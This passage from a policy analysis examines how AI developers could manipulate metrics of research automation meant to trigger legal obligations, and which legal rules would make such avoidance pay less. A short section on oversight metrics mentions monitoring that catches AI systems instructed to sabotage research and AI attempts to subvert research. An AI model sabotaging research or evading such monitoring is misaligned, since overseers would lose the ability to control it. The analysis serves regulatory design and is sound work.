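| 0.80 | 3.6 points | 13.3 points |
| 0.60 | 4.0 points | 8.2 points |
| 0.36 | 5.3 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.20 | 6.4 points | 6.6 points |
| 0 | 8.0 points | 8.2 points |

A regulator that ignored manipulation would give the task count a weight of 0.80 and expect an error of 3.6 points, but the actual error would be about 13 points. The best weight is about 0.36, which cuts the error to 6 points. Dropping the task count would raise the error to 8.2 points, so even a signal that is easy to manipulate is worth keeping at a low weight. If every developer shifted the task count by the same amount, the best weight would return to about 0.80.

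The example also shows why Frankel and Kartik want the decision-maker to commit to a weight. At a weight of 0.36, developers manipulate the task count only moderately, so it looks nearly as accurate as the billing estimate. A regulator that assumed the count would stay that accurate would raise the weight to 0.49. Developers would then manipulate more, and the error would rise to 6.6 points.

Repeatedly adjusting the weights to last year's data can be worse. A regulator that did this every year, starting with a weight of 0.80 on the task count, would move to 0.19, then 0.69, 0.24 and 0.63. When the weight was low, the task count would look trustworthy, so the regulator would raise the weight, and developers would then exploit it.

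The example assumes that every developer manipulates the metric, but with a notch, developers slightly above the threshold have the most reason to. This makes the average shift harder to know, and a regulator that subtracted the wrong average would add an error that the formula doesn't include.

### An experiment with phones in Kenya

The best test of this kind of weighting involved individuals rather than firms. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) recruited 1,557 people in Kenya to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, imitating lending apps that offer credit based on such data. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they paid people according to the app's predictions about them.

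In one experiment, researchers first recorded how people normally used their phones. In later weeks, they offered randomly chosen participants money to change a single behaviour, to measure how easy each behaviour was to change. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent per weekend call to someone outside their contacts led to about one more call. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people. Simple measures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to change than complex ones, such as how much call lengths varied. People at the 90th percentile could change their behaviour 2.5 times as easily as people at the 10th.

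Then the researchers offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app judged them to be, for example, high earners. For some participants, the app used a standard formula, which gave the most weight to the behaviours that had best predicted income before anyone had a reason to cheat. For others, it used a formula that also accounted for how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. The standard formula for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. The adjusted one kept most of the reward for calls but cut the penalty on texts by almost three quarters, because texts were so easy to change. The researchers explained the formula to some participants and kept it secret from the rest.

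The table gives the typical error of each formula, averaged over guesses about income, intelligence and phone activity. Payments averaged about $3 a week.

| | Formula kept secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Adjusted for manipulation | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23 percent. When the adjusted formula was disclosed, its error was only 8 percent higher than that of the secret standard formula. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the study, puts the second figure at 9.3 percent. It estimates that the adjustment removes 59 percent of the error that disclosure adds, with a standard error of 19 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

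This is encouraging for a legal trigger, because its formula has to be public. Secrecy would not be reliable anyway. The later version of the study cites a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules over several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

But the experiment is weak evidence about AI developers. The phone data explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income, so the app predicted income poorly even without manipulation. Participants had a few dollars at stake, while a company facing a $200 million obligation would look much harder for ways around a formula. The researchers also estimated the costs of manipulation from thousands of weekly observations, which a regulator overseeing six developers could not collect.

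A cheaper way to estimate those costs is to ask people to predict how participants would respond. The researchers asked 177 people, from academics to online workers, and the predicted costs were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones. The researchers also held focus groups to find the best ways to manipulate each behaviour, which they compared to hiring hackers to find security flaws. A regulator could similarly pay former laboratory engineers to lower each metric at a cooperating developer without changing its research, and record how much time and help they needed.

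A search for ways to manipulate a metric would not find all of them. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* considers a decision-maker who knows only some of these ways, and judges each decision rule by how badly it could fail. It favours linear rules, such as a weighted average. But a trigger adds a threshold, which makes the decision all-or-nothing, so the result does not apply to it directly.

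### Twelve metrics compared

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Ten track how much of the research AI does, and the other four measure how well people oversee AI systems or how often those systems misbehave. The table covers eight of the ten, along with four that companies or evaluators already use: code written by AI, tasks led by AI, the ratio of agents' work to people's, and how much of the pace of progress is due to AI.

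No one appears to have measured how hard it would be for a developer to move any of these numbers, so the ratings are judgements. They assume that the developer wants a low reading. "Outside records" means records that the developer does not control. The last column covers cases where a developer lowers the metric by changing its work, because a purely clerical change never lowers the risk.

| Metric | Manipulation cost | Depends on definitions | Outside records | Warning | Does a real cut lower the risk? |
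|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Low | Somewhat | Tests of public models | Early | Rarely |
| Staff surveys | Low | Heavily | None | Early, but unreliable | Hardly |
| Controlled trials | Medium | Somewhat | Only if an outsider runs them | Fairly early | Hardly |
| AI-written code share | Low | Heavily | Few | Early, then stops being informative | A little |
| Tasks led by AI | Low | Very heavily | None | As it happens | Partly |
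| Agent-to-human work ratio | Low to medium | Heavily | Some computing bills | As it happens | Partly |
| Headcount | High | Somewhat | Payroll and tax records | Late | Partly |
| Compute distribution | Medium | Heavily | Cloud providers' logs | As it happens | Mostly |
| Capital share | Medium | Somewhat | Invoices and accounts | Late | A little |
| Compute efficiency | Medium | Somewhat | Tests of public models | Late | Mostly |
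| AI-attributable pace of progress | High for the pace, low for the cause | Heavily | Tests of public models | Late | Mostly |
| Permission lists | Low on paper, higher if software enforces them | Somewhat | None | Early | Yes |

No metric does well on every criterion. Metrics that give early warning tend to be easy to manipulate, because they rely on tests and judgements that the developer controls. Those backed by outside records are mostly late, because layoffs and invoices come only after the work has changed.

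Late warning is a particular problem because research speed doesn't rise evenly with automation. Chan and colleagues point out that research could be mostly automated but still wait on one human task, such as setting its overall direction. Automating that task might greatly speed up progress but barely change the metrics. In the simple formula from the start, raising AI's share from 50 to 60 percent speeds up research from 2 to 2.5 times the old pace, but raising it from 90 to 95 percent takes it from 10 to 20 times. Understating AI's share by five points therefore hides a much larger speedup when automation is nearly complete.

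### Tests, trials and surveys

Benchmark scores are the most obvious source of early warning. Chan and colleagues consider them highly feasible because companies already publish them. Developers now have reason to publish their strongest results, but a trigger would give them reason to withhold them. The easiest way to get a low score would be to put little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities.

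An outside evaluator could make manipulation considerably harder by choosing unpublished tasks and running the model with the developer's own best tools. Scores would still be a poor measure of how close a laboratory is to full automation, because benchmark tasks are tidier than research and most of them test software engineering. Lawmakers who care about how well a model chooses research ideas would need new tests, and there is less agreement on what counts as a good answer.

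Controlled trials seem more trustworthy. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing people alone, AI systems alone, and the two working together. They rate this as only moderately feasible because experts are expensive and the organisers have to set rules for how people and AI systems cooperate. Results are also hard to compare from year to year because the participants change.

Random assignment doesn't stop a developer from choosing tasks that produce the result it wants. A developer that wanted AI to look dependent on people would test it on long, vague projects, which favour teams that include people, rather than on clearly defined tasks, which favour AI systems working alone. An outsider could prevent this by drawing tasks at random from the developer's real work queue, but METR's experience with programmers who held back tasks suggests that this would get harder as people came to rely on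 AI.

Staff surveys are cheap, but the Opus 4.6 survey showed how much answers can depend on wording and follow-up questions. People may also change their answers once they know the answers have consequences. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study from Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to understate ownership by 16 percent in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. Employees at an AI company may have a similar reason to understate automation, since a trigger could delay their projects and reduce the value of their shares.

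A survey would be better if an independent organisation ran it and used the same questions for every developer, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Even then, it deserves only a small weight in an index and is more useful for finding discrepancies. If a developer's records show little automation but a third of its researchers say that AI does most of their work, an inspector should find out why.

### Counts of AI's work

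Counts of the work AI does depend on how the developer divides and labels tasks. The invented laboratory with 60 AI-led tasks could report that AI leads anywhere from 6 to 60 percent of its tasks without changing its research, so this share would have a large *v* in the weighting formula. Relabeling tasks would also be easier for developers with detailed work records.

Another problem with the share of code that AI writes is that it can't exceed 100 percent. At a company where AI already writes over 80 percent, the share can rise by less than 20 points, however much more of the research AI takes over. People and AI also edit each other's code, so it can be unclear who wrote it. Chan and colleagues mention a standard for labelling AI-generated code proposed by the software company Cursor. A label that the coding tool attached automatically would be harder to change later than a monthly estimate,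 but an employee could still avoid it by copying the agent's code into a file by hand.

In the ratio of agents' work to people's, the agents' work is fairly easy to check because computing logs can show how long they ran. The people's work is harder to check because the developer decides who counts as a researcher, and OpenAI, for example, uses the word broadly. A regulator could measure the agents' computing use instead of their hours, so that an agent didn't appear to do less when it got faster, but more efficient models would still lower the figure.

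Another of the 14 metrics would track how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues imagine software that monitors researchers' screens and sorts their work into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI systems and reviewing their output. If researchers moved from writing code to reviewing it, that would be strong evidence of automation. Falsifying the records would take the cooperation of many employees, which makes this metric harder to manipulate than a survey.

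However, whoever writes the software also chooses its categories. If it counted reviewing an agent's experiment as "analysing results", people would appear to be doing the research themselves. The software would also miss ideas that people have away from their computers, and many employees would dislike being watched. It would work better for periodic audits of a sample of staff, with an outsider defining the categories.

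### People, money and chips

A developer's staff and budget could also reveal automation. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the number of researchers at each company by team and seniority, excluding product, marketing and legal staff. Keeping unneeded researchers to inflate this number is expensive. If each researcher costs $1 million a year and automation lets a laboratory do without 400 of them, keeping them all costs $400 million, twice the cost of complying with the invented law. Calling 400 product engineers researchers costs almost nothing, but inspectors can check the titles against payroll records and public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn.

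Headcount may not fall when automation rises. People can become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around them, so a laboratory may keep hiring until no human tasks remain. Funding and the job market also affect hiring. Like the billing estimate in the example, headcount is hard to manipulate but inaccurate even when everyone is honest. If surplus researchers spent their time checking AI's work, keeping them would also make the laboratory safer.

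Capital share is the fraction of research spending that goes to computing. Chan and colleagues rate it as highly feasible because companies already separate these costs for budgets and tax. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, a capital share of 80 percent. Lowering the share to 75 percent by hiring people would cost another $667 million. If the developer instead bought $500 million of its computing through a contractor and recorded the cost as research services, it would reach 75 percent for little more than the contractor's fee.

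An auditor could trace that payment, but capital share can also be misleading without any manipulation. If the price of computing fell by 20 percent, the same developer's capital share would drop from 80 to about 76 percent with no change in how it did research. A single very large training run would raise the share even if people had planned every detail.

How a company divides its computing is more informative. The relevant figure is how much goes to internal inference, which includes the coding and research agents that employees use. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with the computing that serves customers, so that ordinary growth doesn't look like automation. Developers track their computing closely because it is expensive, and cloud providers have their own logs.

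But developers could still relabel computing from one category to another. Suppose a developer uses 25 percent of its computing for internal inference and 35 percent for customers, so internal use makes up 42 percent of all inference. If it relabels two fifths of the internal use as model evaluation, that share falls to 30 percent. It could also lower its prices so that customers use its models more. If customer use rose by half, internal use would fall to 32 percent of inference, with the same number of agents doing the same research. A regulator should therefore look at the amount of internal inference as well as the ratio.

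A developer can't easily reduce the compute its research agents use without doing less automated research, unless the agents become more efficient or move to another company. This is the main reason to give the measure a large weight. However, outside records of this compute are incomplete, because cloud providers may not know what a job is for and some developers own their data centres. An inspector would need to sample individual jobs and look at what the agents were doing.

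Secrecy is another obstacle. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and priorities. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. But a trigger that applies to individual developers requires figures for each one, so the regulator would have to see those figures and keep them confidential.

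### The pace of progress

Measures of speed don't require knowing who did the work. Chan and colleagues define compute efficiency as the yearly reduction in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a score that took 100 units of computing last year takes 50 this year, efficiency has doubled.

A measured gain in efficiency can depend on the scale of the comparison. Chan and colleagues cite a study that compared two language model designs, the transformer and the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that scale. A developer that wanted to report slow progress could run its comparisons on small models and justify this by citing the cost of training large ones.

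Efficiency also doesn't measure the best performance anyone can reach, and it can rise for reasons other than automation. Outsiders can compare the prices and scores of public models, but in 2024 many companies stopped disclosing how much computing they used for the first stage of training. Outsiders have no data to compare for models that companies keep internal.

The pace of progress due to AI is closer to what many lawmakers fear. Developers compete on capability, so slowing their real progress to avoid a trigger would put them at a disadvantage, and it would give the public some of the extra time the rule was meant to provide. But the measure also depends on how much of the pace is attributed to AI, and the developer holds most of the evidence and can emphasise other causes.

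A lawmaker could base the trigger on the overall pace of AI progress, whatever its cause. Such a trigger would be harder to manipulate, but it would also cover a developer that sped up only by buying more chips. That may be acceptable if the rule is meant to give society time to adapt, but the pace of progress doesn't show whether people are still in charge of the research.

### Permissions and oversight

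A permission list records what AI systems may do and what kind of human approval they need, for example to change production code, start a training run or open sensitive data. It can give early warning because a company has to decide what its agents may do before they do it. Unusually, a developer that tightens its permissions to stay under a trigger also reduces the danger that an agent will do something harmful unsupervised.

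That holds only if practice matches the list. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may grant exceptions easily and that approval may be perfunctory. If software enforced the permissions, it could record who approved each action and when. An inspector who found that one engineer had approved 200 training runs in a minute would know that the engineer had not properly reviewed them. A developer could also split one large run into several that were each too small to need approval, so the rule would have to apply to the combined size of related runs.

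A list of permissions doesn't show how much research AI does. An agent that is allowed to start any experiment might start only three a week. The list also doesn't measure reliability, so a developer that gives very reliable agents broad permissions could look worse than one that gives unreliable agents narrower permissions.

Chan and colleagues' remaining measure of automation is a survey about important decisions, such as whether to start a training run or release a model. The people responsible would record whether AI had generated the options, analysed the data or made the recommendation they adopted. Researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. But such decisions are few, and a named person could sign the form for each one, so a false answer would be riskier than in an anonymous survey. An auditor could compare the form with the messages and documents from the same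 week.

The four oversight metrics are a poor basis for a trigger. They measure how often monitoring catches an AI system instructed to sabotage research, how models behave in tests for misconduct, how many defects turn up in AI's work, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. A developer can report fewer incidents and defects by looking for fewer, so a trigger based on those counts would discourage monitoring. The metrics are better suited to setting what a developer must do once a trigger applies, because a company that improves its monitoring to earn lighter obligations has done what lawmakers wanted.

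### Combining the metrics

Chan and colleagues recommend using their metrics together because each has different weaknesses. The most robust combination for a trigger probably has three parts: the amount and distribution of computing, checked against job logs; researcher headcount, checked against payroll records; and tests that outsiders run on the developer's strongest internal model. The computing figures show automation as it happens, the outside tests give earlier warning, and headcount is the hardest to change. Enforced permission lists would also be useful, because avoiding them tends to make research safer. The share of tasks led by AI could have a small weight, and inspectors could use staff surveys to decide where to look.

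How the rule combines the metrics matters as much as which ones it includes. Suppose a developer is over the threshold on all three main metrics, and getting under it costs $20 million for the tests, $90 million for computing and $150 million for headcount. Compliance costs $200 million, as before. Suppose also that each metric has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly putting an honest developer over the threshold.

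| The trigger applies when | Cheapest way to avoid it | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All three metrics are over | $20m | 0.1% |
| Any two are over | $110m | 2.8% |
| Any one is over | $260m | 27% |

Only the rule triggered by a single high reading makes avoidance more expensive than compliance, but it would wrongly cover more than a quarter of honest developers. A regulator could reduce that harm by using one high reading to trigger an outside inspection, and imposing the full obligations only if the inspection confirms the reading. The inspection would take some of an honest developer's time and require some access, but a dishonest developer would still have to lower all three readings to avoid it.

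A weighted average falls somewhere between these rules, because a very low reading on one metric can offset high readings on the others. A developer that can easily lower one metric could exploit this. Limiting how far any single metric can pull down the index would help.

### How a developer would attack the combination

A developer facing this combination would probably start with the outside tests, since they are the easiest to influence. It could give evaluators an older version of its model, or the newest version without the tools its own researchers use. Evaluators can guard against this by using the job logs to see which models the developer's agents run. They could then insist on testing the model that used the most internal computing in the previous month.

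The developer might respond by reclassifying its agents' jobs. It could log an agent that runs experiments all night as an evaluation or as reinforcement learning. The regulator would need a rule for mixed jobs, such as counting any whose results the researchers use, and inspectors who understood the jobs. Agents could relabel thousands of jobs quickly, so the most automated laboratories might also be the best at understating their automation. This would shrink the reported difference between the laboratories the regulator most needs to tell apart.

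Headcount would be harder to manipulate, but a developer could buy a smaller company with many researchers and little automation, or give its surplus staff nominal research jobs. Comparing headcount with computing use would expose some of these tactics. For example, if a laboratory reported 2,000 busy researchers and few agents but its internal inference had tripled in a year, it would need to explain the increase.

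Moving the automated work to another company would defeat all three metrics at once. The agents' computing would appear in the other company's bills, the people who supervised them would be on its payroll, and the strongest internal model might belong to it. In the worked example, moving the work costs $120 million a year, which is less than complying would cost and less than half the cost of lowering the metrics separately. Adding more metrics would not help, because they would also miss the work that had moved. The regulator would need a rule about whose computing, staff and models count toward a developer's metrics.

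## Legal rules that make avoidance pay less

A developer can avoid even a trigger with good metrics by moving its automated research to another company, so the trigger needs rules about whose work counts. It also needs rules against the other routes, such as skipping the test or dipping below the threshold for two weeks. The table matches each route to a rule that would make it less worthwhile. Lawmakers have used most of these rules in other fields, mainly merger control and online platform regulation, but none yet applies to research automation.

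| Route | Rule that blocks it | What a developer could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Moving research to an affiliate or contractor | Count all research whose results the developer may use | Buy the research after someone else has finished it |
| Splitting companies, rerouting bills | Judge the substance of the arrangement | Make a real split for a business reason |
| Not running the test | Duty to measure, with a presumption of crossing | Measure badly |
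| Weak tests, generous counting | Signed attestations and protected whistleblowers | Keep staff from seeing the total |
| Lowering the easiest metric | Two independent triggers | Lower both |
| Dipping on the measurement date | Rolling averages and unannounced dates | Hold back all year |
| Waiting for a definition to go out of date | Power to update definitions | Lobby whoever updates them |

### Whose research counts

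Legal tests based on ownership or control miss contractors and minority partners. A law could instead count all research whose results a developer has the right to use before the public does, whoever carries it out. If AI led 60 of a developer's 100 research tasks and the developer sent 21 of those 60 to a contractor, the law would still count 60 of the 100 tasks as AI-led, because the results come back to the developer. A pension fund with shares in five AI companies would have no research to count, because it receives only dividends.

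In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) take a similar approach to the cost of building a model. They treat legal entities in formal partnership as one developer, so that companies can't stay under a threshold by dividing a project among themselves.

A developer could still avoid a trigger by having a friendly company do the research, on the understanding that the developer will buy the results once the work is finished. Lawmakers could add a look-back period, so that research counts if the developer acquires it within, say, two years of its completion. This would also cover ordinary purchases of start-ups, which is probably acceptable in a law about the pace of AI progress, because bought research speeds up the developer just as its own would.

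### Judging the substance of an arrangement

American law requires companies to notify the government of large mergers and wait before completing them. Under a one-sentence rule that dates from 1978, *§ 801.90* (2010), the Federal Trade Commission disregards any transaction or device meant to avoid this duty and applies the law to the substance of the deal.

In an example from the regulation, a company wants to sell a chain of twenty separately incorporated hardware stores for $60 million, when sales above $50 million required a filing. The buyer and seller sign five $12 million contracts that close on five successive days. Each contract is below the threshold, but the rule treats them as one sale. A similar clause in an AI law would let a regulator disregard a foreign affiliate that paid for a laboratory's agents while the same researchers directed them from the same offices.

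A substance clause is weaker against a genuine split. In one informal interpretation, FTC staff considered an investor who planned to transfer shares to a trust before a deal, partly to avoid disclosing other holdings. They accepted the transfer because it was not a sham, and said that the reasons for it therefore did not matter. By that reasoning, the clause would not cover a laboratory that truly handed its agents to an independent contractor, even if it did so only to escape the trigger. The clause therefore has to work alongside a broad rule about whose research counts.

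The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates the largest online platforms, called gatekeepers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and one of its services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years running. Article 13, as reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, forbids companies from splitting a service "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to get round these thresholds. If the European Commission suspects a split, it can demand the information it needs to check, and it can designate the company as a gatekeeper despite the split.

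Apple told the European Commission that it ran five app stores, one each for phones, tablets, computers, televisions and watches, and that only the phone store met the thresholds. The Commission treated the stores as one service. *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023) cites Article 13 and also an annex to the law that treats services in the same category as distinct only if people use them for different purposes. In July 2026 the EU's General Court agreed that the stores were one service, according to *The General Court dismisses Apple's actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The court found that all five stores connect app developers with users, and that the differences Apple described came mainly from the devices.

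The court's published reasoning did not depend on Apple's motives. This may be the most useful lesson for a research automation trigger, because motives are hard to prove and a good lawyer can give a business reason for almost any company structure. A law could define a research programme by its purpose, so that teams in two companies working on the same family of models would count as one programme whether or not anyone meant to avoid the rule.

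Article 13 also forbids gatekeepers to undermine their obligations, for example through interface design, and the record there is worse. In *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?*, the campaign network EDRi accuses almost all gatekeepers of deliberate circumvention. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) is more positive about the law, but says some gatekeepers have taken approaches that may delay or limit compliance. The Commission had opened seven non-compliance cases by April. Two ended in fines, for Apple and Meta, one closed after Apple made changes, and four were still open. The Commission has found it easier to establish which companies are covered than to make them do what the law intends, and an AI regulator should probably expect the same.

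### A duty to measure

If the law doesn't require developers to measure, a developer that suspects it is over the threshold can skip the test and pay nothing. The law could instead presume that any developer without a valid measurement has crossed the threshold. In the earlier example, where the test costs $5 million and the developer has an even chance of being over, skipping the test would then cost $200 million, while taking it would cost $105 million on average. Only a developer more than 97.5 percent sure of being over would skip the test, and it would comply anyway.

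According to the official text of the EU's Digital Markets Act on EUR-Lex, a company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. If it doesn't, and then fails to supply the information the Commission requests, the Commission can designate it as a gatekeeper using whatever information it has. The Commission can do the same to a company below the thresholds that persistently obstructs an investigation.

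The EU AI Act's presumption is slightly different, because it infers a model's capabilities from the measured amount of computing used to train it. No published decision appears to address a developer's attempt to rebut it, so the DMA again offers the better record. A company that meets the DMA's thresholds may argue that it is an exception, but it carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly call into question" the presumption. Apple did this for its messaging service, iMessage, and the Commission opened an investigation in September 2023. Five months later, it decided not to designate Apple for that service.

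Both laws put the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. This matters even more for research automation than for platforms, because outsiders can estimate how many people use an app store but have little idea how much of a laboratory's research its agents do. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy also worked this way, treating a model as over the threshold if Anthropic could not show that it was under.

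A presumption only works if the law specifies what counts as a valid measurement. Otherwise a developer could satisfy the duty with a vague survey. The rule could list acceptable methods and apply the presumption to any developer that used others without the regulator's agreement.

### Dates, signatures and witnesses

If the law measures automation only in the last two weeks of December, a laboratory at 60 percent can get under the threshold for about $7.7 million. With a twelve-month rolling average, the laboratory would have to keep automation ten points lower all year, at a cost of $200 million. But if automation rises steadily by 20 points a year, a twelve-month average is always ten points behind the current level, while a three-month average is only 2.5 points behind. A law could calculate both and apply the higher, so that a developer could not escape the rule through a short dip or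 a fast rise in automation.

Unannounced measurement dates have a similar effect. If the regulator picked one of the year's 26 fortnights at random, a dip in one fortnight would have a 1-in-26 chance of working. The dip would save the laboratory $7.7 million on average, the same amount it would cost.

Requiring a signed attestation would create a legal duty to give the kind of confirmation that METR requested from Anthropic. A named executive could have to confirm that evaluators tested the strongest model in internal use, with the tools researchers normally give it, and that the count included all research whose results the company could use. Running a weak test or leaving out a contractor's work would then be evasion instead of avoidance, and the executive would have a personal reason to ask how staff produced the figure.

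An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes some way in this direction. According to the National Law Review, it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks or a developer's compliance with its own safety framework, but protects reasonable statements made in good faith. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the worked example, the expected penalty had to reach $150 million to stop misreporting under a notch, so fines of this size would matter mainly for the publicity.

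Employees can make avoidance more likely to be exposed, but only if the law protects them when they report it. Avoidance breaks no rule, so a whistleblower law that covers only violations would not protect an engineer who revealed that her company had moved its agents to a contractor to get under the threshold. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), a response from the Institute for Law & AI to a California policy report, calls for protecting anyone who discloses a danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law or policy. It adds that protecting only reports of broken company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Illinois protects reports of violations and of conduct that creates a substantial public safety risk, but the engineer might struggle to show that moving the agents to a contractor created such a risk. A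 research automation law could explicitly protect reports of trigger avoidance and require developers to show staff the reported figure and how they calculated it.

### Seven principles for counting

All these rules depend on a count, and if a law doesn't specify how to count, the developer can choose the method. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting the money and computing that go into a model.

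1. Count everything the developer spends on the project, including discarded versions, data preparation and any larger model whose outputs helped train the final one.
2. Leave out the cost of free, open resources that others made. A regulator may still want to count those that the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months, because a developer could otherwise publish a half-finished model and then exclude it.
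3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if it doesn't also make the model more capable.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical to get.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and computing, either of which triggers the obligations.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

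Their example for the first principle is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues object that this figure omits the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs they say helped train V3. They also criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that represents large AI companies, which would count the complete training run but not discarded branches. If a developer used 0.9 × 10^26 operations for the final run and 0.1 × 10^26 for each of three abandoned versions, the total would be 0.9 × 10^26 by the Forum's method, below California's threshold, and 1.2 × 10^26 by Casper and colleagues' method, above it.

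These principles concern the cost of a model, and Casper and colleagues leave out human labour, so the count would not give the share of research that AI does. Most of the principles also apply to counting agents' work. That count should include failed experiments, because an agent that ran ten experiments to get one success did research in all ten. Itemised reports would let an inspector see which jobs a developer had classified as evaluation and why.

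The case for two triggers also applies to research automation, but the choice of triggers matters. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can reduce a model's computing by buying data from people, which costs more, or reduce its cost by generating data with machines, which takes more computing. It's harder to reduce both. With the invented costs from the comparison of metrics, a developer could get under the thresholds for both tests and computing for $110 million, less than the $200 million cost of compliance. Getting under the thresholds for both computing and headcount would cost $240 million. But headcount changes late, so lawmakers who chose that pair would lose some early warning.

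### Capability research under a safety label

The exemption in Casper and colleagues' third principle has a good purpose, because developers would have reason to run fewer safety tests if those tests pushed them towards a threshold. But developers can also use the exemption to avoid a threshold, by relabelling research that makes their models more capable as safety research.

If the law didn't count safety research, the laboratory with 60 AI-led tasks out of 100 could relabel 21 of them as safety research and get just under the threshold. Sending those tasks to a contractor would have the same result.

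The incentive is much stronger if the obligation is to fund safety research. The Institute for Progress proposal would encourage a developer over the threshold to shift chips and staff towards research that makes automation safer. If the law required 30 percent of an $8 billion computing budget to go to such research and a developer spent 10 percent, real compliance would take $1.6 billion a year away from other work, eight times the cost of the invented law. Relabelling $1.6 billion of that other work as safety research would take only some paperwork. The developer would appear to have tripled its safety research, and officials might relax while its capability research continued at full speed.

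The "safety" label is often hard to dispute because the same result can serve both safety and capabilities. Some work is clearly safety work, such as filtering images of child abuse out of training data or testing a model for national security risks. But a method that lets a weaker model supervise a stronger one could help people control future systems and also help a developer train them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clean division and that companies engage in "safetywashing". They propose requiring developers to give a rigorous justification that an auditor can check.

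An auditor would struggle to judge the effects of research before anyone knew its results, so a law could make the exemption provisional. If a developer later used exempt research to train a more capable model, the work would go back into the count for the year in which it was done, and the developer would have to meet any obligations it had avoided. A law could instead exempt only research that the developer publishes. A company would hesitate to publish a valuable training method just to get it classified as safety work. Some genuine safety research would be too dangerous to publish, though, and would have to go to the regulator in confidence.

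Developers should also have to describe a project the same way for all purposes. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler imported its PT Cruiser as a passenger car, which escaped a tax on light trucks, and then took out the rear seats and seatbelts so that it counted as a light truck under environmental rules. An AI developer could likewise describe a project to the regulator as safety research and to investors as the core of its next model. If the law required investor documents to use the same description the regulator received, the developer would have to give up the benefit of one description or the other.

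The best solution may be to drop the exemption for safety research and keep it for monitoring. Safety research done by agents is automated research, so there is reason to count it under a law about research automation. A model that reads transcripts to catch misbehaving agents produces no research, and counting its computing would discourage developers from watching their agents. This change would protect the measure, but an obligation to fund safety research would still require someone to decide what qualifies.

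### A charge that rises gradually

The rules so far make avoidance more expensive. Lawmakers can also make it less rewarding by replacing the notch with a gradual charge. Suppose the invented law charged $10 million for each reported point above 50 percent, up to $200 million, instead of the full $200 million at 50 percent. As before, misreporting by *m* points costs $0.5 million × *m*² and carries no penalty.

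Each point of understatement now saves a developer $10 million. Understating by a tenth point costs $9.5 million and by an eleventh $10.5 million, so the developer stops at ten. The table compares the two laws for developers that can misreport but not hold back.

| True level | Report under the notch | Total cost | Report under the gradual charge | Charge paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
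| 55% | Just under 50% | $12.5m | 50% | $0 | $12.5m |
| 60% | Just under 50% | $50m | 50% | $0 | $50m |
| 65% | Just under 50% | $112.5m | 55% | $50m | $100m |
| 72% | 72% | $200m | 62% | $120m | $170m |
| 80% | 80% | $200m | 80% | $200m | $200m |

A developer at 65 percent reports 55 and pays $50 million, whereas under the notch it reported just under 50 and paid nothing. Developers still misreport, but never by more than ten points, so a regulator that receives a figure of 55 can infer something close to the truth. The range of true levels that could produce a report of 50 shrinks from 20 points to ten.

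The penalty needed to stop misreporting also falls. No developer gains more than $50 million from understating, so an expected penalty of $50 million is enough, compared with $150 million under the notch. A regulator with a one-in-four chance of catching a false report would need a fine of $200 million instead of $600 million.

The gradual charge has drawbacks even in this simple model. Developers between 70 and 75 percent, who reported honestly under the notch, now understate because understating by ten points is enough to cut their bill. Under the notch, they would have had to understate by more than 20 points to save anything. The cap keeps developers above 75 percent honest, because a developer at 80, for example, would have to understate by more than ten points before its charge fell at all. A report is also a less reliable guide to the true figure if developers differ. A developer that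 can misreport at half the usual cost will understate by up to 20 points, so it would report 50 percent if the true figure were 65. If developers can also hold back, each one just above the lower end of the capped range does so by up to 2.5 points, and the developer at 65 percent reports 52.5.

The charge does little to discourage restructuring. In the example, moving the research to where it isn't counted costs $120 million a year, which is less than a developer above 67 percent would pay in total, so the rule about whose research counts is still necessary.

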